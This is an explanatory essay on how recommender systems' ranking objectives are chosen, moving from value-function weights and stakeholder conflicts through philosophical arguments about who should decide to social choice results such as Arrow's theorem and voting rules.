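# Choosing the objectives of recommender systems: who decides, and how contested goals become system behaviour

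## How a recommender ranks items and where its goals enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without an explicit query. They fill social media feeds, news apps, music playlists, shopping pages and lists of job openings. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from search engines, which need a query and personalise their results much less.

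Since the person has typed no request, the people who build the system must decide what makes a good list. Their answer is the system's objective, the quantity that the system, or the team running it, tries to increase. Users, the creators of the items, the company and people who never open the app may each want a different objective. Someone then has to express the chosen objective as arithmetic that a computer can carry out millions of times a minute. The arithmetic is simpler than its reputation suggests, and most of the argument over recommenders is about one step in it.

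### From a vast pool to a short list

Most large recommenders share a design. Moderators and automated classifiers first remove items that break the platform's rules. Three stages follow, which *Better Feeds*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute guide, calls candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025).

Candidate generation cuts the pool, which can hold billions of items, down to the few hundred or few thousand that might suit this person at this moment. The method has to use little computation per item because it covers so many, so engineers tune it to let in too many items. Ranking then scores each remaining item, using slower models that draw on dozens or hundreds of facts about the item, the person and the context. Re-ranking adjusts the order by comparing the items with one another, for instance to break up a run of posts on one topic. Scoring items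 one at a time cannot do this, because variety depends on the whole list.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a live version of this pipeline through the code that X (formerly Twitter) has published. When a person opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the person follows and accounts they do not. Models predict how the person will engage with each post. Both before and after the ranking, filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety, and a last step adds advertisements.

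Goals enter at every stage, including in the moderation rules and in the number of candidates drawn from accounts the viewer does not follow. X's code also contains a factor that scales down posts from those accounts. Its default is 0.75, though Bekavac and Mayer note that the live system may override that value. Whoever sets the factor decides how far a person's own choice of accounts should outweigh the platform's guesses. The ranking score has the most influence on what appears at the top, and it includes the value the platform assigns to each action a user might take.

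### The value function

Ranking consists of two steps. Models first estimate how likely this person is to respond to this item in each of several ways: by liking it, commenting on it, sharing it, hiding it. A formula, the value function, then combines those estimates into a single number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one response, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives to that response. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predictions as forecasting and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". An engineer can check a forecast by showing people the post and counting the likes, but can check whether a comment is worth five likes only if someone has already said what the score is for.

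This example uses two posts and three predicted responses. The third prediction is the probability that the person would say they valued the post if surveyed.

| | Like | Comment | Valued if surveyed | Score with weights (1, 5, 0) | Score with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 0 for the survey answer, post A scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 and post B scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.12 = 0.70, so post B ranks first. With a weight of 1 on everything, post A ranks first, by 0.92 to 0.52. The predictions are identical in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from the weights.

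Post A ranks first whenever the like weight plus four times the survey weight exceeds the comment weight. So a company that values comments could keep the comment weight at 5 and the like weight at 1, and any survey weight above 1 would still put post A first. At a survey weight of exactly 1, the posts tie with a score of 1.00 each. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the order, because only the ratios between the weights matter.

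Disputes over goals are settled here, whether or not the people involved know it. A principle such as "favour conversation" or "respect people's time" doesn't affect the ranking until someone turns it into numbers like these. Real platforms have such numbers. X's latest published weights are about 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*.

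Adding the terms together is a value judgment, just as setting the weights is. Li and Gao point out that a sum makes every response exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, so enough predicted likes will make up for a complete lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights. They propose instead a gate that scales a post's score down until its predicted replies and quotes pass a threshold. In their simulation, calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. The gate reduced it substantially. The point about sums follows from algebra, but the size of the gate's effect on a live platform is unknown because the simulation depends on assumptions about how people share.

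Some systems have no such list of weights. In the design that Moehring and colleagues describe as more complex, engineers write rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, then train a neural network to predict that value directly. The rules still reflect a judgment about what each behaviour is worth, but that judgment is harder to find in the training labels than in a formula.

### What can go into the formula

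Likes and comments are only two of the many signals a recommender can use to rank items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and several research bodies, and sorts the available signals into six kinds.

| Signal | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
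| Quality metric | A score for an item that is the same for every viewer, with a good end and a bad end | Informativeness, toxicity or spam score |
| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the overall experience, or about a general attitude | Satisfaction with the platform |
| User control | A setting that changes what the person sees in future | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |
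| Retention | Whether users keep coming back to the platform | Daily or monthly active users |

Some of the six fit into a value function more easily than others. Engagement fits easily because people produce huge amounts of it just by using the app. Survey answers are scarce, and people can't rate a post they haven't seen, so the 0.70 for post A would also have to be a prediction. To make it, the platform asks a small sample of people about particular posts, trains a model on their answers and applies the model to everyone else. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item-level surveys. One of them reported that such models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people give. That is a weak signal for any single post, but it can still shift the average over many thousands of posts.

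A quality metric gives an item the same score for every viewer, based on what a paid rater, a classifier or a hand-written rule has determined to be informative or toxic. Retention and user-level surveys describe a person rather than an item, so they don't give a post a value to add to its ranking score. Companies mostly use these two measures to evaluate the ranking rather than to compute it, which is one reason it is so hard to say what a platform "maximises".

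### Four things a company can maximise

Critics often say that platforms maximise engagement, and companies often reply that they aim for long-term satisfaction. Both can be right about the same system. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue an objective.

| Level | What it steers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | The goals of a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, how often people see rule-breaking content |
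| Holdback objective | A team's results, typically over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout: a group of users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a feature, after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function objective | The order of items in one person's feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

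A company might judge its staff by retention, its topline metric, while its value function contains only predicted clicks and comments. Clicks and comments then serve as a proxy for retention, and the proxy fails if getting more of them doesn't bring people back.

The levels also differ in how soon effects appear. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives the example of a news site that recommends articles with clickbait headlines. Clicks rise immediately, but readers are later disappointed by the articles and stop trusting the recommendations. A two-week launch test could record the rise in clicks and end before the loss of trust shows, while a year-long holdout might detect both.

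Even a company with a clear topline goal will struggle to work out which weights serve it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, retention experiments must be so large and long that a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Past usage data give more precise estimates, but they mix the effect of the ranking with hidden differences between users who saw different items. The workshop found no consensus on best practice. Jannach notes that retention at Netflix is already so high that detecting any effect of a change to the recommender requires a very large sample of users.

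People negotiate when goals conflict. The 2022 preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which draws on the experience of authors who work on large platforms, describes an imaginary team that wants to make news recommendations more politically diverse. If the change works but engagement drops, the team has to negotiate with colleagues over whether the extra diversity justifies the loss. If it wins, it sets up "guardrails", numerical limits on how much any later change may reduce diversity. Without them, another team working on a different metric could unknowingly undo the change.

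### Whose goals

The negotiators in that story all work for the company, but a ranking's stakeholders, the people it affects, are a much larger group. Stray and colleagues name users, creators, platforms and non-users, including society in general. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, divide them more finely and add, for example, the songwriter who earns royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of the song, and children given books that a recommender suggested to their teacher.

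*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) formally describes how the meaning of a recommender's score changes when the system serves several parties. In a system built purely for the user, an item the user prefers should never score below one the user likes less. A multistakeholder system can break that rule, because the operator may raise an item's score out of fairness to its supplier. The score is then only a number for sorting, and "recommended for you" explains at best part of why an item was recommended.

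In hotel booking, one of Jannach's examples, guests, the platform and property owners have different interests. A guest wants a room that suits their taste and budget. The platform takes a commission, so it may gain by ranking slightly more expensive hotels higher. Property owners want as many suitable guests as possible to see their rooms, and the platform may have to promise every owner some exposure to stop them from leaving. Providing that exposure can push a better match down the guest's list. The interests of creators and operators can also conflict. Burke and colleagues imagine a music service that earns more by favouring famous artists, at the expense of lesser-known ones trying to build an audience. They also quote a Spotify page that tells listeners, at the bottom, that the cost of content "or whether we can monetize it" may influence what Spotify recommends.

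The wider public's interests also conflict with those of each of these parties. A user may want only entertainment, while society benefits if people are informed. Creators want to say what they like, but other people may feel threatened by it. A job site might get the most clicks by showing each opening to the people most likely to respond, and so end up showing some jobs mostly to men. That outcome concerns agencies that enforce equal treatment in hiring, and Burke and colleagues point out that the agencies' requirements can be legally binding on the operator.

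Users also compete with one another for some items. Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that two people who are recommended the same job become rivals for it, whereas recommending a hit song to one listener takes nothing away from the next.

### What a single user wants

Even a platform that served only the user, and none of the other parties, would have to choose between two kinds of evidence about what the user wants. Revealed preference is what a person appears to want, judging by behaviour such as what they click, how long they linger and what they share. Stated preference is what they say they want, in a survey or through a setting. In the worked example, post B is ahead on comments and post A is ahead on the survey answer, and the two sets of weights reflect different views about which evidence to believe.

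Data on behaviour is plentiful, but it is poor evidence of what people want. Stray and colleagues list reasons why people's actions depart from their preferences, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. A comment may also express either delight or fury. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

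Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study that measured one version of this gap. Researchers surveyed 715 users of X about their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values, and compared the answers with the posts in the users' algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts they follow. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Because the survey asked about general values and not the posts themselves, and people may enjoy posts that conflict with their values, the result doesn't show that users wanted those posts removed.

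Asking people directly also has faults. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often got quite different answers when they asked users whether a post made them angry and whether it would anger other people. On five-point scales, they found it hard to get any answer other than a 4 or a 5. People also tend to give answers that others would approve of. The line between the two kinds of preference is also unclear. Moehring and colleagues class a purchase as a stated preference, but they also list purchases among the ambiguous signals because people buy on impulse.

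Anyone setting a recommender's objective therefore faces three questions. Who decides what the system is for? When those people want different things, what procedure turns their wishes into one ranking? And once the weights are in place, how does anyone make sure the running system does what the weights were meant to achieve?

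## Arguments over who should decide

Suppose a company finds that its feed makes supporters of rival parties more hostile to one another, but that people enjoy the feed anyway. It changes the ranking weights so that fewer hostile posts reach the top. One critic objects that calm is the wrong goal, because some quarrels need to happen in public. Another likes the goal but questions the company's right to pursue it on everybody's behalf. People often treat these as a single objection, although the company could answer either one without answering the other.

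### Good goals and the right to impose them

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, treats ranking as a form of government. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) defines governing as settling, carrying out and enforcing the norms of a community, which platforms do for the people they connect. He asks what such power is used for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. He uses Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, to show that the answers can differ. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but in his view it has no authority to govern because Facebook alone decided to create it.

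In *Lecture II*, Lazar (2024) imagines an advanced AI that runs all public communication, serves everyone's interests in it and shares the benefits fairly. Lazar thinks there is still a question of whether the AI has the right to rule, though anyone who cares only about outcomes would see no such question. In Lazar's view, people whose shared life is arranged by someone else are neither that ruler's equals nor in charge of themselves, however well things go.

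Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind writing about AI in general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that reasonable people hold different moral views, and that even someone who had found the true morality could not count on persuading everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that morality into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on people who disagree. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. Gabriel also distinguishes principles that are justified from principles that people have actively endorsed, and holds that endorsement can make a principle binding in a way that good reasons alone do not.

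*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* illustrates the difference between choosing good values and having the authority to choose them for others. It lists about thirty values for recommenders, from privacy to awe, drawn from earlier compilations and a workshop of roughly 40 people, nearly all of them US-based. Of the 29 who described themselves beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The organisers expected this bias, added African and feminist ethical traditions to correct for it, and did not present the result as universal. The list may well be good, but a platform that adopted it worldwide would still owe its users in Jakarta or Lagos an explanation of why that group's judgement should bind them.

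Lazar grants that recommender systems carry lower stakes than state power and should therefore meet a lower standard, but he points to how many people a platform reaches, how much of their lives it affects and how few executives control it. On that reasoning, a film recommender needs much less authorisation than a feed through which a country conducts its politics.

### Why giving people what they choose is not neutral

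Designers can't avoid the question of who should decide by imposing no goal and giving people what they choose, because in practice they have to settle several contested matters before anything counts as a "choice".

Someone has to decide whose choices count. Recommenders record the activity of accounts, and Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that a whole family may share one Netflix account, while one person may keep two. People without accounts leave no clicks. A person can also have conflicting preferences in different roles. Someone may want the cheapest product when shopping, regardless of packaging or shipping distance, but would prefer less waste if asked as a citizen. A system trained on purchases follows the shopping preference.

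The designer also decides which options people choose from, since nobody can click on a post that candidate generation left out. Over time, those options affect people's tastes. Lazar objects to relying on users' preferences partly because platforms help to form them. Gabriel makes a related point, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, that people with few opportunities may learn to want little. Data on their choices would then record the effects of deprivation as preferences.

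Another question is whether to honour impulsive or reflective choices. Besides the gap between what people do and what they want, Gabriel points to addiction and to preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. A designer could instead aim for what people would want if they were rational and well informed, but somebody would have to design the filter that corrects the observed behaviour. The filter would not remove every malicious wish either, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

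Showing posts in chronological order seems more neutral, and Lazar concedes that it has a real advantage, because nobody has to set themselves up as a judge of which posts are worth more than others. But users must do the sorting themselves, and the platform gives up most of its ability to slow harmful material or direct public attention to a common problem. The platform also still decides what to remove and what formats people can post in. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) add that whoever posts most often becomes the most prominent, and they conclude that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place".

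Lazar's general reason for this is that a law can leave a subject alone and let people do as they please, but a platform has no equivalent. It has to build every option it offers, and its ranking has to put every post somewhere.

Some rankings are less partisan than others. Lazar wants platforms to favour goods that people can use whatever else they believe, such as reliable knowledge, the ability to organise and freedom from deception. That aim is much less sectarian than promoting one party's programme. But he expects people to disagree about what counts as deceptive, and someone will have to decide.

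### The company that runs it

The simplest argument for the operator is ownership. The company built the service, pays for it and forces nobody to use it, so it may run it as it likes within the law. Lazar accepts part of this, arguing that platforms may remove posts that break their rules because otherwise they would have a duty to help everyone speak, however obnoxiously. But owning a service is a weak basis for a right to govern relations between other people, and a ranking can determine whose complaints are heard and whether one group can harass another.

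Operators can instead appeal to editorial freedom, arguing that a feed, like a newspaper's front page, expresses editorial judgement that no official may dictate. Lazar replies that a party who shapes the power that others hold over one another cannot call its principles mere self-expression. That reply is incomplete, because a newspaper also shapes how its readers regard each other. The better distinction is that a newspaper mostly publishes what it has commissioned or selected, whereas a social platform arranges what its users say to one another. A streaming service that ranks its own films is closer to the newspaper. The editorial argument is therefore stronger for some recommenders than for others, regardless of how courts treat it under free-speech law.

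Another argument, based on competition, is that users who dislike a ranking can leave, so staying amounts to consent, and companies that choose badly will lose customers. Lazar replies that a person who leaves a dominant network loses access to everyone on it and doesn't change how it runs. Lazar also argues that staying shows consent only if there was a decent alternative, so a choice between two awful platforms gives neither any authority, and that one user can't consent to harms that fall on someone else. A defender of competition might still say that the threat of exit disciplines companies, even if it doesn't authorise them. That seems right for faults that users notice and dislike, but the threat gives a company no reason to fix a fault that its users enjoy.

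Lazar accepts that, where regulation and public alternatives are missing, a company that competently tries to serve the public's interests in communication can have provisional authority. In Lazar's view, the company should meanwhile help to bring about rules that would give that authority a democratic basis.

### The person using it

The argument for letting users decide begins with autonomy. Their attention is their own, they know their purposes better than an engineer does, and what they read is mostly their own business, so each person should set their own ranking. DiResta and Kramer describe a working attempt at this called MySky, which has more than 60,000 daily users and provides an adjustable feed on the social network Bluesky. One set of sliders controls where posts come from, and raising one source lowers the others. Another set controls how far the ranking favours posts that are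 engaging or constructive, and how it handles politics. Users therefore make trade-offs that a company's engineers would normally make out of sight.

In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) raise a serious objection to relying on user controls. Doing so shifts responsibility for preventing harm onto users, who may be unable to manage the controls they nominally have. People with more skill end up better protected. Filtering out a subject can also reveal that the user finds it distressing or unacceptable.

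Using the sliders is optional, as a defender can point out, but anyone who leaves them alone gets the default, and DiResta and Kramer themselves stress how much power defaults have. The makers of MySky also had to decide that "constructive" deserved a slider and what the word would mean. User control does transfer power to users, though the operator still chooses which controls to offer and where they start. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* adds that feeling in control is different from having control, so a platform could offer sliders that reassure people and do little else.

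The premise easiest to challenge is that what people read is their own business. It holds well for music but less well for posts about vaccines or their neighbours.

### Everyone the ranking affects

Milano and colleagues give examples of harm beyond the platform. A popular recommended route can damage a wildlife reserve, and false vaccine claims that spread through a feed can lower a population's immunity. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also counts the people an item is about, such as a community in the news, among those affected. User controls such as sliders don't give any of these parties a say in what is recommended.

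The democratic argument is that rankings affect people who never chose them, and people subject to a power should authorise it, so those affected should decide together. Lazar supports it with a case about harms that no individual causes. A man sits in a tank and will drown if the water passes 700 litres. A thousand people each press a button that adds one litre and earns them a small reward. Together they kill him, though no single press makes the difference between life and death. Lazar argues that online hostility often works like this, with the platform combining many trivial acts into one serious harm. Punishing each contributor would be out of proportion. He would have the platform show such posts to fewer people, because it is what combines them.

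It is unclear who counts as "everyone affected" and how billions of people would decide. Lazar worries that most people don't want to spend time governing a feed. Companies could then stage what he calls participation theatre, in which the public votes but the company controls the agenda and what happens after the vote. He proposes that a democratic body set a broad mandate and leave daily operation to someone else. This would spare people constant votes, but it leaves open which body should set the mandate.

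Gabriel offers three fair procedures, and each gives something different when applied to a feed.

One is to look for an overlapping consensus, principles that people with different world views can accept for their own reasons. Human rights are his leading candidate. He notes a trade-off: rights against being harmed have wide support but rule out only a few things, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. A right to bodily safety could be grounds for a platform not to promote incitement to violence, but it could hardly settle whether a comment should weigh as much as five likes.

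Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position. Here, they wouldn't know whether they will be a heavy user, an unknown songwriter or the target of a mob. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and, more tentatively, human control and some priority for the worst off. Because the agreement is imaginary, it can show that a principle is fair, but not that any actual person has endorsed it.

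Gabriel's remaining option is discussion and voting, which actual endorsement requires. It can give principles a legitimacy that the other two options lack, though he concedes that no voting rule is free of paradox and that someone must first decide who gets a vote. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes that prior step explicit by arguing that principles for AI are legitimate only if people first have the right to speak about them and influence them.

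### Editors with a public mission

Professional editors can serve the public without polling it. They are trained to judge what matters and why, and at a public broadcaster they have a duty to someone other than advertisers. Lazar considers platforms modelled on the BBC. The state would fund them and instruct them to "inform, educate, and entertain", but would not run them. Public broadcasters already use recommenders, and Silvia Milano, quoted by the University of Exeter, says these systems automate some editorial judgements.

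Automation forces editors to define their mission exactly, and the main difficulty is that "serving democracy" has no single meaning. Natali Helberger and Sanne Vrijenhoek, University of Amsterdam researchers who co-wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, have studied what different theories of democracy require of news. Helberger's 2019 article *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* and her later work with Vrijenhoek lead to roughly the following demands.

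| Model of democracy | What citizens need | What a diverse news feed does |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Freedom to pursue their own interests | Fits each reader's interests, even if readers then share few stories |
| Participatory | Common knowledge for taking part in public life | Shows everyone the main issues, with views roughly in proportion to their place in society |
| Deliberative | Contact with opposing reasons | Gives competing views equal room, in calm language |
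| Critical | A challenge to dominant opinion | Gives extra room to marginalised voices, angry ones included |

The same feed can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 80% of a country holds one view on a question and 20% holds the other. A participatory feed would show the two views at a ratio of about four to one, a deliberative feed would show them equally, and a critical feed might show the minority view more often. An editor's promise of "diversity" is therefore vague unless it specifies which kind.

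Opponents say it is paternalistic to let a newsroom's theory of democracy determine what everyone reads. Editors can answer that they work under a public charter, put their names to their decisions and can lose their jobs. That answer depends on the charter really coming from the public and on readers being free to go elsewhere. But if too many readers leave, the public feed will have little influence, and Lazar observes that private companies tend to be better at making things entertaining and that people go where other people already are. If an excellent public feed had no audience, the companies running commercial feeds would still make most of the decisions about what people read.

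### Elected governments

Unlike the others who might set a recommender system's objectives, an elected government has a mandate from voters and the power to make a company obey. The argument for government control is that if ranking is a kind of governing, its aims should be set by the institution accountable to the people being governed.

Lazar calls democratic authorisation the gold standard but doesn't want states to run feeds. A public sphere exists partly to hold the state to account, and a government that controls the ranking can hide its critics' posts. Powers that democracies create also become available to authoritarians. In addition, companies often apply EU rules worldwide to save money, so people outside the EU live under rules they had no vote on.

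Lazar replies that legislatures should set the broad aim and require platforms to meet it, with very large fines for failure, but stay out of operational decisions. They should also change the incentives so that companies no longer profit from surveillance and engagement. This proposal is in some tension with his first lecture, which argues that a state cannot simply hand its authority to a private company, because the people a company governs should authorise it themselves. A mandate from a parliament is better than none, but on Lazar's own principles it is incomplete, most obviously for users in other countries.

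### A feed that people enjoy and that divides them

The company's hostile feed can serve as a test case, with invented numbers. Each of 1,000 users picks a heated feed or a calm one. The heated feed gives the person who picks it 3 points of enjoyment, but the hostility it stirs up takes 0.005 points from everyone in the community. A user who switches to calm loses 3 points and avoids only 0.005 points of harm, so nobody switches. Yet when all 1,000 pick the heated feed, each bears 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 points of harm and ends up 2 points worse off than if everyone had picked the calm one.

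User control fails here even with perfect sliders and perfectly informed users, because each slider governs only one person's feed. Milano and colleagues recognise this pattern as a public-good problem, in which individually sensible choices defeat a shared interest. Competition does not solve it either, because a user who leaves gives up the 3 points and still bears 4.995 points of harm from the others, so the operator has little reason to fear losing users. In a vote, however, the same users would unanimously choose the calm feed for everyone, even though each keeps choosing the heated one individually.

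If the harm from each user's choice were only 0.002 points per person, each user would bear 2 points of harm and gain 3, so users would vote to keep the heated feed. People who don't use it would lose 2 points each and gain nothing, so whether the feed is kept would depend on whether they have a say.

A government could charge the company for the harm without choosing any posts. Lazar compares maximising engagement to burning fossil fuels, which is profitable only while others bear the harm. But the charge requires an official measure of hostility, and whoever controls that measure decides which anger counts as damage. Editors would make the same decision more openly. A deliberative editor would reduce hostility in the feed, while a critical one would first ask who is angry with whom, and might keep posts by people protesting against mistreatment. Lazar rejects strict norms of civil debate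 because they favour the already privileged. He asks only for enough tolerance and trust that people can still act together, and a feed that steadily breeds hostility would undermine both.

Comparing points assumes that a user's fun and a stranger's fear can be measured on the same scale, but Milano, in *Evaluating recommender systems*, warns that the interests of different stakeholders may be hard to compare from any neutral standpoint. It also treats every harm as something that enough enjoyment can outweigh. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi distinguish losses of utility from violations of rights, and note that designers usually work with utility because it is easier to build in. If the heated feed drives people to harass a minority, members of that minority can object that no amount of entertainment justifies the harassment.

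Even if everyone accepted the points and agreed that all those affected should decide, the outcome could depend on the procedure. With the lower harm, the heated feed gives users 1,000 points in total and takes 2 points from each non-user, so adding up the points favours the calm feed once there are more than 500 non-users. If everyone votes for their own interest, the calm feed wins only with more than 1,000 non-users. With 700 non-users, adding up the points would end the heated feed, but a majority vote would keep it.

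## What theory says about combining conflicting preferences

Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Whether the heated feed is chosen could depend on whether people add up points or take a vote, even if everyone's interests stay the same. The theory's best-known results identify desirable properties that no single rule can combine.

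### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose three stakeholders must choose among three versions of a feed. Version a favours enjoyable posts, b gives new creators more exposure, and c favours calm discussion.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | a | b | c |
| Creators | b | c | a |
| The public | c | a | b |

Users and the public prefer version a to b, users and creators prefer b to c, and creators and the public prefer c to a. Every version loses to another by two votes to one, even though each stakeholder's own ranking is consistent. If the company chooses through a series of two-way votes, the order of the votes decides the result. If a faces b first, a wins and then loses to c, but if b faces c first, b wins and then loses to a. Whoever sets the order can make any version win by keeping it out of the first vote.

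Cycles like this can't occur with an odd number of voters if the versions lie on a single line, say from calmest to most heated, and each voter likes a version less the further it is from their favourite. So a dispute about calm alone is easier to vote on than one about enjoyment, exposure and calm all at once.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem applies when at least two voters rank at least three options, and the rule must produce a complete ranking without cycles. It concerns four conditions:

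- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how voters order those two, wherever they place a third option.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions, so a designer has to decide which one to give up. Two-way majority voting fails the first because it turns the rankings in the table into a cycle, which is not a ranking. Some rules may still be better than others, and a rule may break a condition only rarely.

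### Arrow's conditions inside a recommender

Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, applied this reasoning to collaborative filtering, the technique of predicting what one person will like from other people's ratings. The prediction is a function of everybody's known preferences, so it is formally an aggregation rule. Three of Arrow's conditions carry over almost unchanged. The system must always produce a prediction for a title that somebody has rated. If everyone else rates one film above another, the system must predict the same order. The predicted order of two films that the person hasn't rated must not depend on what others think of a third unrated film. In their example, opinions of *Waterworld* should not affect whether the system predicts that someone will prefer *Ishtar* to *The Apartment*.

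Their fourth condition, scale invariance, requires the prediction to stay the same if one user's ratings are all stretched or shifted, because some people give nines freely and others rarely go above six. Pennock and colleagues showed that the only systems satisfying all four conditions pick one other user and copy that user's order for everything the person receiving recommendations hasn't rated. The system may choose this "nearest neighbour" by comparing past ratings, and if the neighbour hasn't rated some titles, it uses a second neighbour for those. In Arrow's terms the neighbour is a dictator, though a fairly harmless one, since each person can have a different neighbour.

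Most systems of the time averaged the ratings of many users instead, which breaks scale invariance. Suppose Ana gives film X a 9 and film Y a 5, while Ben gives X a 2 and Y a 4. The totals are 11 for X and 9 for Y. If Ben expressed the same preferences on a scale three times as long, his ratings would be 6 and 12, the totals would be 15 and 17, and Y would come first. The fourth condition can be weakened so that the result must stay the same only when every user's ratings are multiplied by the same factor, though a different constant may be added to each user's ratings. A weighted average is then the only permitted way to combine them. Averaging therefore assumes that a one-point difference between Ben's ratings means as much as a one-point difference between Ana's.

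Independence is easier to give up in a recommender than in an election. Many later recommenders learn from all ratings at once, so opinions of *Waterworld* change other predictions by helping to show which viewers have similar tastes. Users have no reason to object if this improves the predictions. An engineer can check a predicted rating against what the person later says, but no later observation shows whether a collective decision was right. Pennock and colleagues expect designers to care more about accuracy than about axioms. Another early paper, *Trust-based recommendation systems*, applied the same method to recommendations that travel through networks of people who trust one another, and again found that no system can satisfy all the axioms it treated as natural.

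The problem of scale is harder to escape, since it returns whenever a platform adds up what different people want.

### How the voting rule picks the winner

Even without a cycle, sensible rules can give different results. For example, three voters might rank the options a, b, c while two rank them b, c, a.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | a, by 3 to 2 |
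| Copeland | Gives an option one point for each rival it beats head to head | a, with 2 points |
| Ranked Pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the largest majority down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | a |
| Borda | Gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third | b, by 7 to 6 |
| Approval, if everyone approves their top two | Counts approvals | b, with 5 |

Under the Borda count, a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so b wins. The argument for a is that most voters rank it first, while the argument for b is that nobody ranks it last, as two of the five voters do with a. The ballots alone don't determine which of these matters more.

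Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If c, which every voter ranks below b, is removed, a beats b by 3 points to 2. Someone who wants b to win can therefore add an option that has no chance of winning. In a recommender, the stage that generates candidates can change the result of any later Borda vote in the same way. Borda is still popular, and researchers working with a food-donation service used it to combine the preferences of the service's stakeholders.

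*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to using majoritarian rules to find statements that a divided group can share, because these rules override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. The paper proposes choosing from the proportional veto core, which lets a group of voters block a share of the options roughly in line with its share of the votes. In the example, two voters out of five can block one option out of three. They would block a, and only b would remain. Bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people who usually disagree approve of, has a similar aim.

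### Adding up welfare

Preference rankings don't show how strongly each party feels. A social welfare function instead combines the parties' numerical utilities into one score for each policy. Suppose two ranking policies affect three groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 81 |
| Second policy | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |

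The first policy has the higher sum, and the second has the higher minimum and product. A utilitarian uses the sum, which counts a point of benefit equally whoever receives it. The minimum depends only on the worst-off group. The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from the second policy to the first multiplies the utility of two groups by 1.5 each but divides the third group's by five, so the product falls.

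Each formula has awkward consequences. Maximizing the sum would favour (20, 0, 0) over the second policy. Maximizing the minimum would favour the second policy over (9, 9, 4.9), sacrificing six points of benefit to spare one group a tenth of a point. Designers can also choose a position between these extremes. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method with a parameter, *p*, that runs from utilitarian at *p* = 1 to egalitarian at *p* = ∞. Applied here, the method raises each group's shortfall from a perfect 10 to the power *p* and favours the policy with the smaller total. At *p* = 1 the totals are 11 and 13, so the first policy wins. At *p* = 2 they are 83 and 57, so the second wins. The result changes at about *p* = 1.4, and few people outside the engineering team would think to ask about that number.

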